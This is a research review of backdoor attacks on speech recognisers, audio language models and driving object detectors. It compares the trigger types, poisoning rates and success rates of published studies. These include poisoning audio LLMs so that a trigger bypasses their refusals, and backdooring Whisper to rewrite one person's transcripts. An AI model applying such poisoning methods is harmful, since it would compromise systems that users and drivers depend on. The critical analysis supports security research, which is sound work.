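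The backdoor worked only in silence, because at every distance the tone reached the phone at a lower level than a normal voice and was too weak to override the spoken word. Success did improve when the user spoke quietly or held the phone further from their mouth. The success rates on edited recordings measure how often the attack replaces a spoken command. An attack that works only in silence could not do that, though it could give a command when nobody has spoken.

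The success rate also fell with distance. It was high for audio played through the laptop only when the phone was right beside it. For audio played through the home cinema speakers, it was above 80% at distances of up to a metre. With 15 trials, that means at least 13 successes, and 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%.

The speech system must also record the tone. A digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so capturing a 21 kHz tone takes more than 42,000 measurements per second. Speech systems usually take only 16,000. However, Koffas and colleagues point out that popular speech-to-text services accept higher rates and that tasks such as classifying music need them.

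Koffas and colleagues add that a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a chosen limit, could stop the attack. A software filter takes extra computing time, and a hardware filter may not suit a device that needs high frequencies for another purpose. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) reports that most voice-controlled systems already filter out sound above 20 kHz, but that some attacks get past these filters by exploiting distortion in the microphone. Koffas and colleagues chose not to use that distortion, so their attack depends on a system that records at a high rate and has no such filter.

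### Rain, whistles and bird calls

Audible sounds avoid the sampling-rate problem, and people may ignore familiar ones. In a study presented at a conference in December 2022, Xin and colleagues used three everyday sounds as triggers (rain, a whistle and a bird call) and compared them with random noise and a 21 kHz tone. Each trigger lasted as long as the recording, and the poisoning rate was 5%. The table shows their results for ten spoken commands.

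| Trigger | Convolutional network, clean accuracy | Convolutional network, success | LSTM, clean accuracy | LSTM, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 92.82% | – | 92.94% | – |
| Rain | 92.24% | 99.22% | 90.78% | 97.74% |
| Whistle | 93.02% | 99.94% | 92.42% | 99.97% |
| Bird call | 92.95% | 99.38% | 91.18% | 96.13% |
| Random noise | 92.68% | 100.00% | 89.98% | 99.98% |
| 21 kHz tone | 90.88% | 14.58% | 89.54% | 2.45% |

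All the audible triggers worked. They reduced the convolutional network's clean accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points and the LSTM's by between 0.5 and 3.0. Xin and colleagues give no error bars. Koffas and colleagues used the same LSTM design, and their accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between clean runs, so the smaller losses could be due to chance.

The tone failed because these recordings have a sampling rate of 16 kHz. (The paper gives 44.1 kHz in one passage but 16 kHz when discussing this failure, and Koffas and colleagues also give 16 kHz for the same collection.) On a second collection, which contains three-second recordings of people eating 20 kinds of food, the tone succeeded 99.79% of the time.

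The tone also reduced both networks' clean accuracy more than any other trigger did. If the lower sampling rate removed most of the tone, the poisoned recordings were little more than ordinary words with wrong labels, which could explain the drop. Flynn and colleagues give the same explanation for why weak triggers reduce clean accuracy on images.

Xin and colleagues then varied three settings separately, using rain as the trigger:

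- Poisoning rate: success passed 90% on both networks at a rate of 2% and came close to 100% at 5%.
- Duration: success exceeded 90% with 0.1 seconds of rain and was close to 100% with 0.8 seconds.
- Blend ratio, the number that multiplies the rain's waveform before mixing: success exceeded 85% at a ratio of 0.1 and was close to 100% at 0.8.

Clean accuracy changed only slightly in all three tests. The rain always started at the beginning of the recording, so the experiments do not show whether its position matters.

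Success fell surprisingly little when the rain was quiet. Cutting the rain's duration from 1 second to 0.1 removes 90% of its energy and reduces a√k, the theory's measure of overall strength, by a factor of 3.2. Cutting the blend ratio from 1 to 0.1 removes 99% of the energy and reduces a√k by a factor of 10. The logarithm in the MFCCs, which compresses differences in loudness, is again a likely reason for the small drop in success.

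The 21 kHz tone needed less time and fewer examples than rain. For the convolutional networks of Koffas and colleagues, 20 milliseconds of tone in 200 recordings were nearly always enough. Rain had to last 100 milliseconds for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, apparently with the poisoning rate still at 5%, or about 1,000 recordings. Rain shares its frequencies with speech and background noise, while the tone was alone in its band, so how easily a network learns a sound depends on more than duration.

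Xin and colleagues also tested the attack with the poisoned recordings labelled correctly. It then required about 1,000 poisoned recordings to succeed more than 90% of the time against the convolutional network, and more against the LSTM.

They argue that everyday sounds are especially dangerous triggers because they can activate a backdoor without the attacker being there. For this to work with rain, the network would have to respond to any rain, but the experiments seem to have used the same recording in training and testing. A test with cicadas is closer to the situation they describe. The researchers recorded people speaking while cicadas sang, used the recordings as poisoned examples, and report that the success rate remained high. They do not report how loud the insects were or how far away. A naturally occurring trigger can also hurt the attacker by setting off the backdoor accidentally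 and revealing that something is wrong.

### Clicks that impersonate a speaker

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* applies sound triggers to a different task, identifying who is speaking. The researchers trained a network on recordings of 5,994 people. Each trigger was a 220-millisecond click from an everyday object, such as a pen or a computer mouse, that made the network identify the speaker as a particular person. The clicks appeared at random positions in both training and testing, so the attack could not depend on exact timing.

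*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* planted between 1 and 50 of these backdoors in a network at once. In one version, the clicks were fixed at the average loudness of the speech (0 decibels). In the other, their loudness varied between −3 and +3 decibels during training, and the researchers then tested three fixed levels. The clean network's accuracy was 92.17%. The table shows average success rates, and its clean accuracy column lists the result for fixed loudness first, then varied loudness.

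| Targets | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Success, fixed loudness | Varied loudness, tested at −3 dB | Tested at 0 dB | Tested at +3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 92.1% / 92.1% | 97.5% | 84.8% | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 92.1% / 92.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 92.0% / 91.8% | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 91.6% / 91.3% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
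| 50 | 16.63% | 91.1% / 91.1% | 66.0% | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about what the decibel figures mean. It defines them as the ratio of speech to click, which would make the clicks loudest at −3 decibels and quietest at +3, so the quietest clicks would have been the most successful. But its discussion uses the same results as evidence that louder clicks work better, which requires the opposite definition. The discussion is probably right, since louder triggers worked better in the rain experiments and the theory predicts the same. Under either definition, a fourfold difference in the click's energy changed the average success rate by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

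Differences between the clicks mattered more. With 20 targets, the least successful click worked 53% of the time and the most successful 93%, although all had the same length, loudness and number of poisoned speakers. Some target speakers may also have been easier to impersonate than others. Researchers who compare one short sound with one long one could therefore mistake some other difference between the sounds for an effect of duration.

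Success generally fell as the number of targets rose. Between 20 and 50 targets, the average number of poisoned segments for each click also fell, from 1,035 to 414, because the total stayed at 20,700. The network may have had too few examples of each click, or too many similar clicks to learn. It rarely confused the clicks with one another, naming another click's target at most 0.35% of the time.

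Clean accuracy was about a point lower in the networks with 50 targets than in those with 1. The poisoning rate also rose from 0.85% with 1 target to 16.63% with 50, which could account for the loss. Training with varied instead of fixed loudness changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

The researchers also tried to fool speaker verification, in which a system checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The system had not heard the victim during training, so the researchers had to target a similar-sounding person from the training data instead. For some very similar pairs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the researchers reused targets chosen without regard to similarity, success rates were mostly below 20%.

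### When the sound is quieter than it was in training

An attacker who plays a trigger in a room can't be sure how loud it will be at the microphone. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) varied the trigger's loudness separately in training and in use. The attack targeted HuBERT, a network trained on large amounts of speech that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription. The trigger was a siren that could start at any point in the recording. The backdoor makes the network's output useless rather than making it produce an answer the attacker chose.

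Yun and colleagues also measure loudness as the ratio of speech to trigger, so a higher number means a quieter siren. At 10 decibels, the siren has a tenth of the energy of the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth. The table shows the word error rate in transcription, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. A high rate means the attack worked.

| Siren in use | No backdoor | Trained at 10 dB | Trained at 15 dB | Trained at 20 dB |
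|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB (loudest) | 14.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 88.2% |
| 15 dB | 12.9% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 20 dB (quietest) | 12.3% | 53.7% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| No siren | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 11.5% |

The paper's table gives the training and test levels the other way round. Its headings must be wrong, because only the arrangement above matches the main results, where a network without a backdoor has an error rate of 14.4% with the siren at 10 decibels.

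When the siren was equally loud in training and use, cutting its energy to a tenth lowered the error rate only from 98.4% to 93.4%. But a network trained with the loudest siren got 53.7% of words wrong when given the quietest one. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern with image patches. A mismatch in loudness may also help explain why the tone failed to override speech on the phone, where it was probably weaker than in the training recordings.

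Quieter sirens in training also did slightly more harm to ordinary performance. In all nine tasks that Yun and colleagues tested, the network trained at 20 decibels did worse on clean recordings than the one trained at 10. The largest difference was in spoken keyword recognition, where accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This agrees with the theory that weak triggers interfere more with the real task. However, the nine results are not independent, because all the tasks use the same backdoored network.

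*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tested the volume of the whole recording, rather than the loudness of an added sound, as a trigger in audio language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. Changing the volume was a weak trigger, whereas added noise succeeded about 89% of the time. Ordinary recordings already differ in volume, so a change in volume does not stand out. A filter that kept only the speech reduced the success rate of the noise trigger to almost zero. Such a filter could also remove a sound placed in the silence before or after a word, where short tones had worked best on the small network tested by Koffas and colleagues.

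### One answer or a whole transcript

Most of these systems give one answer for the whole recording, so a trigger anywhere in it can change the result. But a transcription system produces a sequence of words, and a short sound may affect only the words near it. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of output in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, using a speech language model, which connects a speech network to a language model. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the average speech in the dataset.

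Fortier and colleagues found that one click at a random position could change the model's answer about the speaker's emotion, gender or age, with a success rate of about 94% for each. One click didn't work for transcription, so they had to repeat it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. The model then produced the attacker's exact sentence 99.2% of the time. Its word error rate on clean speech was 2.1%, compared with 2.5% for a model without the backdoor.

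When the researchers repeated the click in the emotion task, success fell by about 10%. They suggest that the model may treat a repeated click as background noise when it has to judge the recording as a whole. Longer triggers usually work better, so this result is an exception. It also differs from the results of Koffas and colleagues, who generally found more success when the trigger affected more windows. But they split a tone of fixed total length, whereas repeating a click adds sound.

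The order of the sounds can also matter. Yun and colleagues trained a transcription backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%. With the bark first, the error rate was 12.5%, close to the 11.4% for recordings without a trigger.

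## Speech triggers made by changing the voice

An attacker can change the speech itself instead of adding a sound. Researchers have made triggers by altering an utterance's rhythm, pitch, emotion or timbre (the quality that makes one person's voice sound different from another's). Like warping an image, such a change affects the whole input, so the trigger has no duration or position of its own.

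### What takes the place of size

In Wang and colleagues' theory, a trigger's effect depends on how far it moves an input compared with how much clean inputs vary in the same direction. For a changed voice, the closest equivalent of trigger size is therefore how much the voice changes compared with how much speakers normally differ.

Suppose the time people take to say a certain word follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. If an attacker stretches recordings to 1.2 times their length, about 16% of ordinary recordings last at least as long as the average stretched one. At 1.5 times the length, the share is 0.6%, and at twice the length it is less than one in a million. A larger change should be easier for a network to learn, and ordinary speakers should trigger the backdoor by accident less often.

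The rarity of the voice property used as a trigger also matters during training, because clean recordings that already have it contradict the poisoned ones. Ordinary yellow squares in road scenes would cause the same problem for a yellow-square trigger.

### Stretched and squeezed words

In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the rhythm of spoken commands. Their software finds the speech in a recording and divides its spectrogram into short frames. It copies some frames to stretch the speech, or merges neighbouring frames to squeeze it. A vocoder, a neural network that turns spectrograms into sound, then produces the new recording, and the software adds silence to restore the original length.

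The table shows success rates for different degrees of change and numbers of poisoned recordings.

| New length of the speech | 50 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 150 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 87.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 89.9% | 95.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 10.7% | 65.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| 1.5 times | 86.7% | 91.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 2 times | 78.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% | 100% |

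On ten words, the 1.2-times stretch with 50 poisoned recordings succeeded no more often than a trigger with no effect would. The 1.5-times stretch succeeded about as often with 50 recordings as the 1.2-times stretch did with 200. A larger change therefore made up for fewer poisoned examples, as the theory predicts for trigger size.

Doubling the length gave no further benefit, and with 50 or 100 recordings it did slightly worse than the 1.5-times stretch. The researchers ran each setting three times but reported no error bars, so this difference may be chance. The 1.5-times stretch also makes the rhythm uneven because it copies a random half of the frames, whereas the 2-times stretch copies every frame. Doubling also makes any word longer than half a second too long for a one-second recording.

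The network may also have learned differences other than rhythm between the poisoned and clean recordings. Every poisoned recording went through the vocoder and had pure silence around the speech, while clean recordings kept their background noise. These differences were not enough to make the 1.2-times stretch work with 50 recordings, but they could explain some of its success with 200. A test with recordings that went through the vocoder at normal speed would separate their effect from that of rhythm.

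### Changed voices compared with added sounds

Yao and colleagues also compared their triggers with six others on four networks. These are the ranges for the older of two versions of a spoken-command dataset.

| Trigger | Poisoned recordings | Success rate | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the spectrogram | 300–350 | 96.5–97.1% | 2.0–2.7 |
| Short noise clip | 300–350 | 93.6–94.6% | 2.7–3.6 |
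| Background sound | 400–450 | 92.5–93.5% | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 400–450 | 93.6–96.4% | 1.2–1.7 |
| Raised pitch with a masking sound | 300–400 | 99.8–100.0% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Another person's timbre | 250–300 | 99.9–100.0% | 0.5–0.7 |
| Speech stretched to twice its length | 150–200 | 99.9–100.0% | 0.5–0.7 |
| Speech squeezed to half its length | 150–200 | 99.9–100.0% | 0.5–0.6 |

The rhythm triggers also needed the fewest poisoned recordings on the newer version of the dataset and in two tests on emotion recognition. But they sometimes lowered clean accuracy more than other triggers did. On the newer dataset, the drop was 1.0 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for timbre triggers.

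The researchers think noise triggers lower accuracy because they damage the speech the network learns from. But a few hundred recordings in a dataset of tens of thousands seem unlikely to do that much damage. In tests by Koffas and colleagues, the ultrasonic tone usually did less harm to accuracy and needed fewer poisoned recordings, so this comparison may not have used the best settings for the added sounds.

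The ultrasonic result is also puzzling because these recordings are sampled at 16 kHz, the rate at which the tone failed for Xin and colleagues. Software that generates a 21 kHz tone at that rate without filtering produces an audible 5 kHz tone instead, which might explain the difference.

The numbers of poisoned recordings are not directly comparable either, because each is the number a trigger needed to reach its own highest success rate rather than a common rate.

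### Voices from a speech language model

In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made triggers with a speech language model, which generates speech from a text and a short voice sample. Their software transcribed each recording, and the model generated the same words in the sample's voice or emotion. They attacked networks that recognized commands or identified speakers, planting three triggers in one network (a male, a female and an angry voice) or five (adding sad and happy voices).

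With ordinary training, each trigger took 200 to 350 poisoned recordings, and success rates were between 95.9% and 98.8%. The researchers then used an algorithm that weights the ordinary task and each trigger so that none dominates the training. With this algorithm, each trigger took only 80 to 130 recordings, and success rates rose to at least 99.1%. The algorithm requires control over training, so someone who only supplies data could not use it.

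Angry and happy voices reached high success rates with fewer poisoned recordings than sad voices did. Most of the clean recordings are neutral, so this fits the idea that a voice trigger's distance from ordinary speech plays the role that size plays for other triggers. Male and female voices worked about equally well.

It is unclear what the networks learned to detect. They must have responded to something narrower than a male or female voice, such as the particular sample voices or traces of synthetic speech. Otherwise nearly every clean recording would have set off the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by less than a point with the balanced training. Every triggered recording was synthetic in both training and testing. In a check with an audio model, emotions were matched more closely than voices, with scores of about 0.97 and 0.74 out of 1. A test on real angry speakers would show whether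 anger itself is the trigger.

*SPBA*'s comparison with added sounds is not independent evidence. Its results for the noise clip and the background sound match the rhythm study's to two decimal places on all four networks, although *SPBA* reports using the newer dataset and a different version of one network.

### Synthetic speech added to a recording

Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, also used synthetic speech, but mixed it into each recording. They used text-to-speech software to generate a snippet 10% as long as the average utterance, and added it four-fifths of the way through. The target label was "angry". They attacked four pretrained speech models on four datasets, in Arabic, French, Mandarin and English.

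Clean accuracy averaged 86.99% without a backdoor and 84.63% with one, over poisoning rates up to 60%. The drop ranged from 0.05 points on the Arabic data to 4.60 on the English data. In one control, a French model without a backdoor usually still gave the correct answer when the snippet was present, so the snippet alone did not usually cause errors.

At a poisoning rate of 60%, the success rates in the paper's table average 96% for Arabic, 75% for French, 47% for Mandarin and 79% for English. (The averages in the paper's text are higher for all four languages.) These rates include recordings that were already angry. The Arabic dataset has only three emotions, so a trigger with no effect would score about 33% if the emotions were equally common.

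The lowest poisoning rate tested was 10%, although the paper's abstract describes the rates as low. In a dataset of 1,200 recordings spread evenly over six emotions, poisoning 60% at random would raise the number labelled "angry" from 200 to 800, which anyone who counted the labels would notice. An attacker with that much control over the data could probably find an easier way to ruin the model. The typewriter click that Fortier and colleagues used on emotion recognition needed a poisoning rate of only 7.5%, although on a different dataset.

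At a poisoning rate of 100%, every training example has the label "angry". Attack success on the English data exceeded 90%, but clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 29%. A model trained this way has learned to answer "angry" to almost everything, rather than only when the trigger is present.

### Speed, accent and volume in audio language models

*Hidden in the Noise* compares several properties as triggers in three audio language models. The researchers trained the models to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the trigger was present. Success means the model gives a harmful answer when the trigger is present, and clean accuracy means it refuses when there is no trigger. The poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives averages for the paper's own set of requests, AudioSafe, and for an outside set, AdvBench.

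| Trigger | AudioSafe, success | AudioSafe, clean accuracy | AdvBench, success | AdvBench, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Emotion | 100% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 98.9% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Changed volume | 4.9% | 89.6% | 6.7% | 70.3% |

Speed worked far better than volume, although both changes affect the whole recording. A volume change brightens a logarithmic spectrogram evenly, while a speed change alters the timing of every sound. (The emotion trigger may not be a pure voice change, because the paper's formula treats it as an added signal.)

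The volume trigger stayed below 6.2% at every poisoning rate tested. The emotion trigger passed 90% at a rate of 3%, while the accent trigger improved gradually as the rate rose. More poisoned examples can make up for a small change only if the model can detect the change.

The volume trigger also lowered clean accuracy the most on AudioSafe, which fits Flynn and colleagues' explanation of why weak triggers do more harm than strong ones.

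On AdvBench, the models failed to refuse about 45% of requests without the accent trigger and gave harmful answers to 53% with it, so the accent itself may have made little difference.

### When the output is a sentence

A backdoor in a transcription system can insert a whole phrase, whereas an attacker would have to poison "forward" and "stop" separately to make a simple command recognizer output "move forward and stop". The poisoned examples in *Hidden in Plain Sound* join the attacker's phrase to the correct transcript, so comparing the whole output with the expected text would mix failures of the backdoor with ordinary transcription errors.

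Fortier and colleagues count a transcription attack as a success only if the output exactly matches the target sentence. *You Are the Trigger* also requires an exact match when the backdoor replaces a person's transcript with a fixed phrase. For the main target, the actor Judi Dench, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time on a medium-sized version of Whisper. For four other actors, the average success rate was between 49.9% and 67.7%.

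The attack used only two minutes of real speech from each target, plus 18 minutes generated by voice-cloning software. The researchers tested it on real recordings from other sessions, so the model could not succeed just by detecting synthetic speech. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut the success rate for Dench to 53.2%, though results varied very widely between training runs.

In another version, the backdoor added or removed "not" in the target's sentences. Two sizes of Whisper already disagreed on about 11% of the words, so such a small change would hardly show in the word error rate. The researchers therefore scored only the words that the backdoor was meant to change. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a model without the backdoor. Adding or removing "not" is probably harder to learn than producing a fixed phrase, because the correct change depends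 on what the person says.

Exact matching can also miss harm to other speakers. In the fixed-phrase attack on Dench, Whisper never produced the attacker's phrase on the FLEURS benchmark, but its word error rate there rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

### Ordinary speakers who have the trigger

The main weakness of these triggers is that ordinary speech may contain them. Clean accuracy partly measures such false activations, but it can hide a serious problem for a small group of speakers. If 0.5% of the test recordings come from unusually slow speakers and every one of those recordings sets off the backdoor, clean accuracy falls by at most 0.5 percentage points. The rhythm triggers lowered clean accuracy by about that much on the older dataset.

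A proper test has to include people whose speech naturally has the trigger property. *You Are the Trigger* does this with speakers who resemble the target in voice, gender or accent. The rhythm study doesn't test naturally slow or fast speakers, and *SPBA* doesn't test speakers who are actually angry or happy.

With Naomi Watts as the target, the medium Whisper model produced the attacker's phrase for 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices, compared with 0.8% for a general group of speakers. Ten of the 16 voices triggered the backdoor at least once. With Michael Sheen as the target, the backdoor had almost no false activations. Voice similarity did not fully predict which speakers triggered the backdoor.

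An average false activation rate can hide large differences between speakers. In a larger Whisper model with Dench as the target, 22 of 320 clips (7%) from people with the same accent set off the backdoor. All 22 came from two people with 20 clips each, so the backdoor replaced more than half of their transcripts. This model responded to Dench 99.5% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the medium model, but its false activation rate for the most similar voices was also higher, at 7.2% compared with 2.8%.

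The false activation rate also depends on the kind of recording. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, had a rate of 3.8% on interview-style clips like those used in training. On FLEURS, the rates were 26% for the smaller version and 19% for the larger one. The smaller version's rate varied widely between training runs.

Even a low false activation rate produces many false activations when the target is one person among many. With the medium Whisper model, the backdoor activated on 90.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of clips from a general group of speakers. At those rates, if a transcription service received 10,000 clips, 10 of them from Dench, the backdoor would replace about 9 of her transcripts and 170 of other people's.

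## Driving perception tested on recorded road scenes

Driving software has to find objects in a scene as well as name them, and it often has to judge their distance too. An object detector does the finding and naming, and gives each of its labelled boxes a confidence score from 0 to 1. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, planted backdoors with four goals:

- False object: the detector outputs a box of the attacker's chosen class around the trigger, such as a "person" on an empty motorway.
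- One wrong class: a trigger on an object changes that object's label.
- All wrong classes: a single trigger in the corner of the image changes the label of every object in it.
- Vanished object: the detector outputs no box for an object that carries the trigger.

An attacker plants these backdoors by adding, relabeling or deleting boxes in the annotations of the poisoned images. Deleted boxes may attract little suspicion, because annotators often miss objects in crowded scenes, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*.

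### A sticker's size in the image

In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is the focal length (in pixels) times its real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.7 metres tall is 70 pixels high at 10 metres and 17.5 pixels high at 40 metres. The table is for a square sign of this size with a 7-centimetre sticker on it.

| Distance | Height of sign | Area of sign | Width of sticker |
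|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 70 pixels | 4,900 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 20 m | 35 pixels | 1,225 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| 40 m | 17.5 pixels | 306 pixels | 1.75 pixels |

As the distance grows from 10 to 40 metres, the sign and the sticker each shrink to one-sixteenth of their area in the image. A trigger of fixed physical size therefore varies in pixel size, and at longer distances it may be too small to have any effect.

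Some researchers paste a trigger with the same number of pixels onto every object, whatever the object's distance. Chan and colleagues used a trigger 29 pixels wide to change or erase the detection of single objects. With the camera in this example, a physical sticker of that pixel width would have to be 29 centimetres wide at 10 metres and 1.16 metres wide at 40 metres, which is wider than the sign.

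Scaling the trigger to the object is more realistic. Luo and colleagues made it 10% of the object's width and height, or 1% of its area. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) used 10% of the shorter side, but capped the trigger at 24 pixels and excluded objects whose trigger would be smaller than 4 pixels. With the example camera, that would exclude every sign more than 17.5 metres away. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers that distance in about 1.2 seconds, so the *BadDet+* success rates mostly apply to signs that are already close.

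### Traffic signs cut out of the scene

Many traffic-sign studies give the classifier an image of the sign alone, so it does not have to find the sign. Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer (2019), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, systematically evaluated backdoors on several traffic-sign datasets. According to Abad and colleagues, the study varied the trigger's colour and shape but not its position, and tested only a simple convolutional network. They also object that it did not analyse which of the trigger's properties mattered most.

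Cropped images of signs are poorly suited to studying the effect of distance, because software usually resizes each one to a standard size before classifying it. A sticker then covers the same share of the input at 10 metres as at 40, although it is blurrier at 40. Testing stickers of different sizes on cropped signs would show how much of the sign a sticker has to cover, but not how far away it still works.

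Kallas (2019) varied the strength of a trigger on images of German traffic signs. The trigger was a pattern of stripes across the whole image, and the poisoned images kept their correct labels. The network was trained on stripes at a strength of 20 and tested at strengths from 20 to 60. The table gives success rates for four target signs.

| Strength in testing | Target 1 | Target 3 | Target 7 | Target 13 |
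|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 39% | 52% | 26% |
| 30 | 81% | 62% | 71% | 48% |
| 40 | 79% | 76% | 83% | 60% |
| 60 | 83% | 87% | 93% | 78% |

Making the trigger stronger than it was in training raised the attack's success rate, as it did when Li and colleagues brightened their patch. At the training strength, the success rate also depended heavily on the target sign, so testing only one target could easily give a misleading estimate of how strong a trigger has to be.

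*FIGhost* (2025) marks traffic signs with fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. Moving the mark to the centre of the sign raised the success rate by only 0.91% on average, and *FIGhost* advises against it because people would notice the mark there. The attack failed at long distances because the sign appeared too small for the network to classify accurately, but began to work once the vehicle was close enough to recognize the sign. A trigger's range may therefore depend on the size of the marked object as well as the size of the trigger.

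### How to score a detector

A tester must first decide whether a predicted box matches a real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 70 × 70 pixel box lies 14 pixels too far to one side, the shared area is 3,920 pixels, the total is 5,880 and the IoU is 0.67. Testers often count an IoU above 0.5 as a match. On a sign 17.5 pixels wide, the same 14-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.11, which counts as a miss.

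For each class, the tester then lowers the confidence threshold step by step and records the share of boxes that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects that have a box (recall). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this value over all classes, and researchers use it on clean images much as they use clean accuracy for classifiers. Chan and colleagues calculate mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

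Chan and colleagues define attack success separately for each goal. For false objects, they measure the share of triggers around which the detector outputs a box of the target class, with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. For wrong classes, they measure the share of other objects whose label changes to the target. They count an object as vanished if its box disappears or its confidence falls below 0.5.

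The mAP on triggered images is a poor substitute for these counts. When Chan and colleagues' attack made a detector miss people, average precision for "person" fell from 76.6% to 27.1%, but mAP fell only from 76.7% to 74.5% because it also averages over the dataset's 19 other classes. A driving system that misses most pedestrians could therefore have a nearly normal mAP.

The fall in mAP can also exaggerate an attack's success. Luo and colleagues used it to judge their attack, with the trigger on every test object. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the mAP on triggered images was 3.75%, but only 44% of the objects had vanished. Many others had duplicate or phantom boxes beside them, which lower precision. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that these spurious boxes appeared because Luo and colleagues' method sets the width and height of the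 poisoned boxes to zero instead of deleting them.

Success rates can mislead too, because a detector may give one object two labels. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the wrong-class attack of Chan and colleagues on Mapillary, a dataset of road scenes with traffic signs. Faster R-CNN gave the attacker's label to 95.7% of the triggered signs, but it still gave the correct label to 85.7% of them. Whether such an attack matters depends on how the rest of the car's software handles the conflicting labels.

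### Trigger size in object detectors

Chan and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with a chessboard trigger at half opacity. The table shows results on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with "person" as the target class. The clean mAP was measured on the backdoored detector.

| Goal | Trigger (pixels) | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, success | Faster R-CNN, clean mAP | YOLOv3, success | YOLOv3, clean mAP |
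|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 9 × 9 | 10% | 98.1% | 69.6% | 98.3% | 78.7% |
| One wrong class | 29 × 29 | 30% | 88.2% | 67.2% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| All wrong classes | 49 × 49 | 30% | 61.5% | 66.4% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Vanished object | 29 × 29 | 20% | 67.3% | 76.7% | 55.3% | 78.2% |

The smallest trigger was the most successful, but this is because the goals differ in difficulty. To output a false person, the detector only has to recognize the trigger, while to erase a person it has to counteract the features of a real one. Clean mAP falls as the trigger grows over the first three rows, but the goal and the poisoning rate change as well. The last row uses a larger training set, so its mAP is not comparable with the others. (The two YOLOv3 figures of 75.7% may also include a copying error, because the paper says that changing every label was always less successful than changing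 one.)

When Chan and colleagues varied only the trigger's size, larger triggers were better at creating false objects and making real ones vanish. A 5 × 5 trigger still worked reasonably well for changing one object's class. They also checked whether the trigger hid people simply by covering them. Detectors without a backdoor lost fewer than 5% of the people who had the trigger placed on them, so covering was not the main cause.

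Luo and colleagues report results separately for small, medium and large objects. The trigger was a white patch that was always 10% of the object's width and height, so it had fewer pixels on smaller objects. The poisoning rate was 5%. The table compares average precision on triggered images for detectors without and with the backdoor.

| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
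|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.7% → 7.7% | 37.7% → 7.7% | 46.5% → 15.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 18.7% → 8.1% | 36.6% → 5.7% | 51.4% → 9.7% |
| TOOD | 22.0% → 9.3% | 40.9% → 9.4% | 53.1% → 19.8% |

Average precision fell by 57% to 61% for small objects, less than for medium ones (77% to 84%) or large ones (63% to 81%). This would be expected if triggers of only a few pixels often fail, but the evidence is weak because the phantom and duplicate boxes that Dunnett and colleagues found may be more common at some object sizes than others. On clean images, mAP fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

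The backdoor also has to work when the trigger's size differs from the one used in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the face and speech attacks, trained a detector with a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner of 640-pixel images, then resized the trigger at test time. When they pasted it over the image, the success rate was 87% at the original 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. When they added the trigger's values to the image instead, the rates at those sizes were 76%, about 30% and about 20%.

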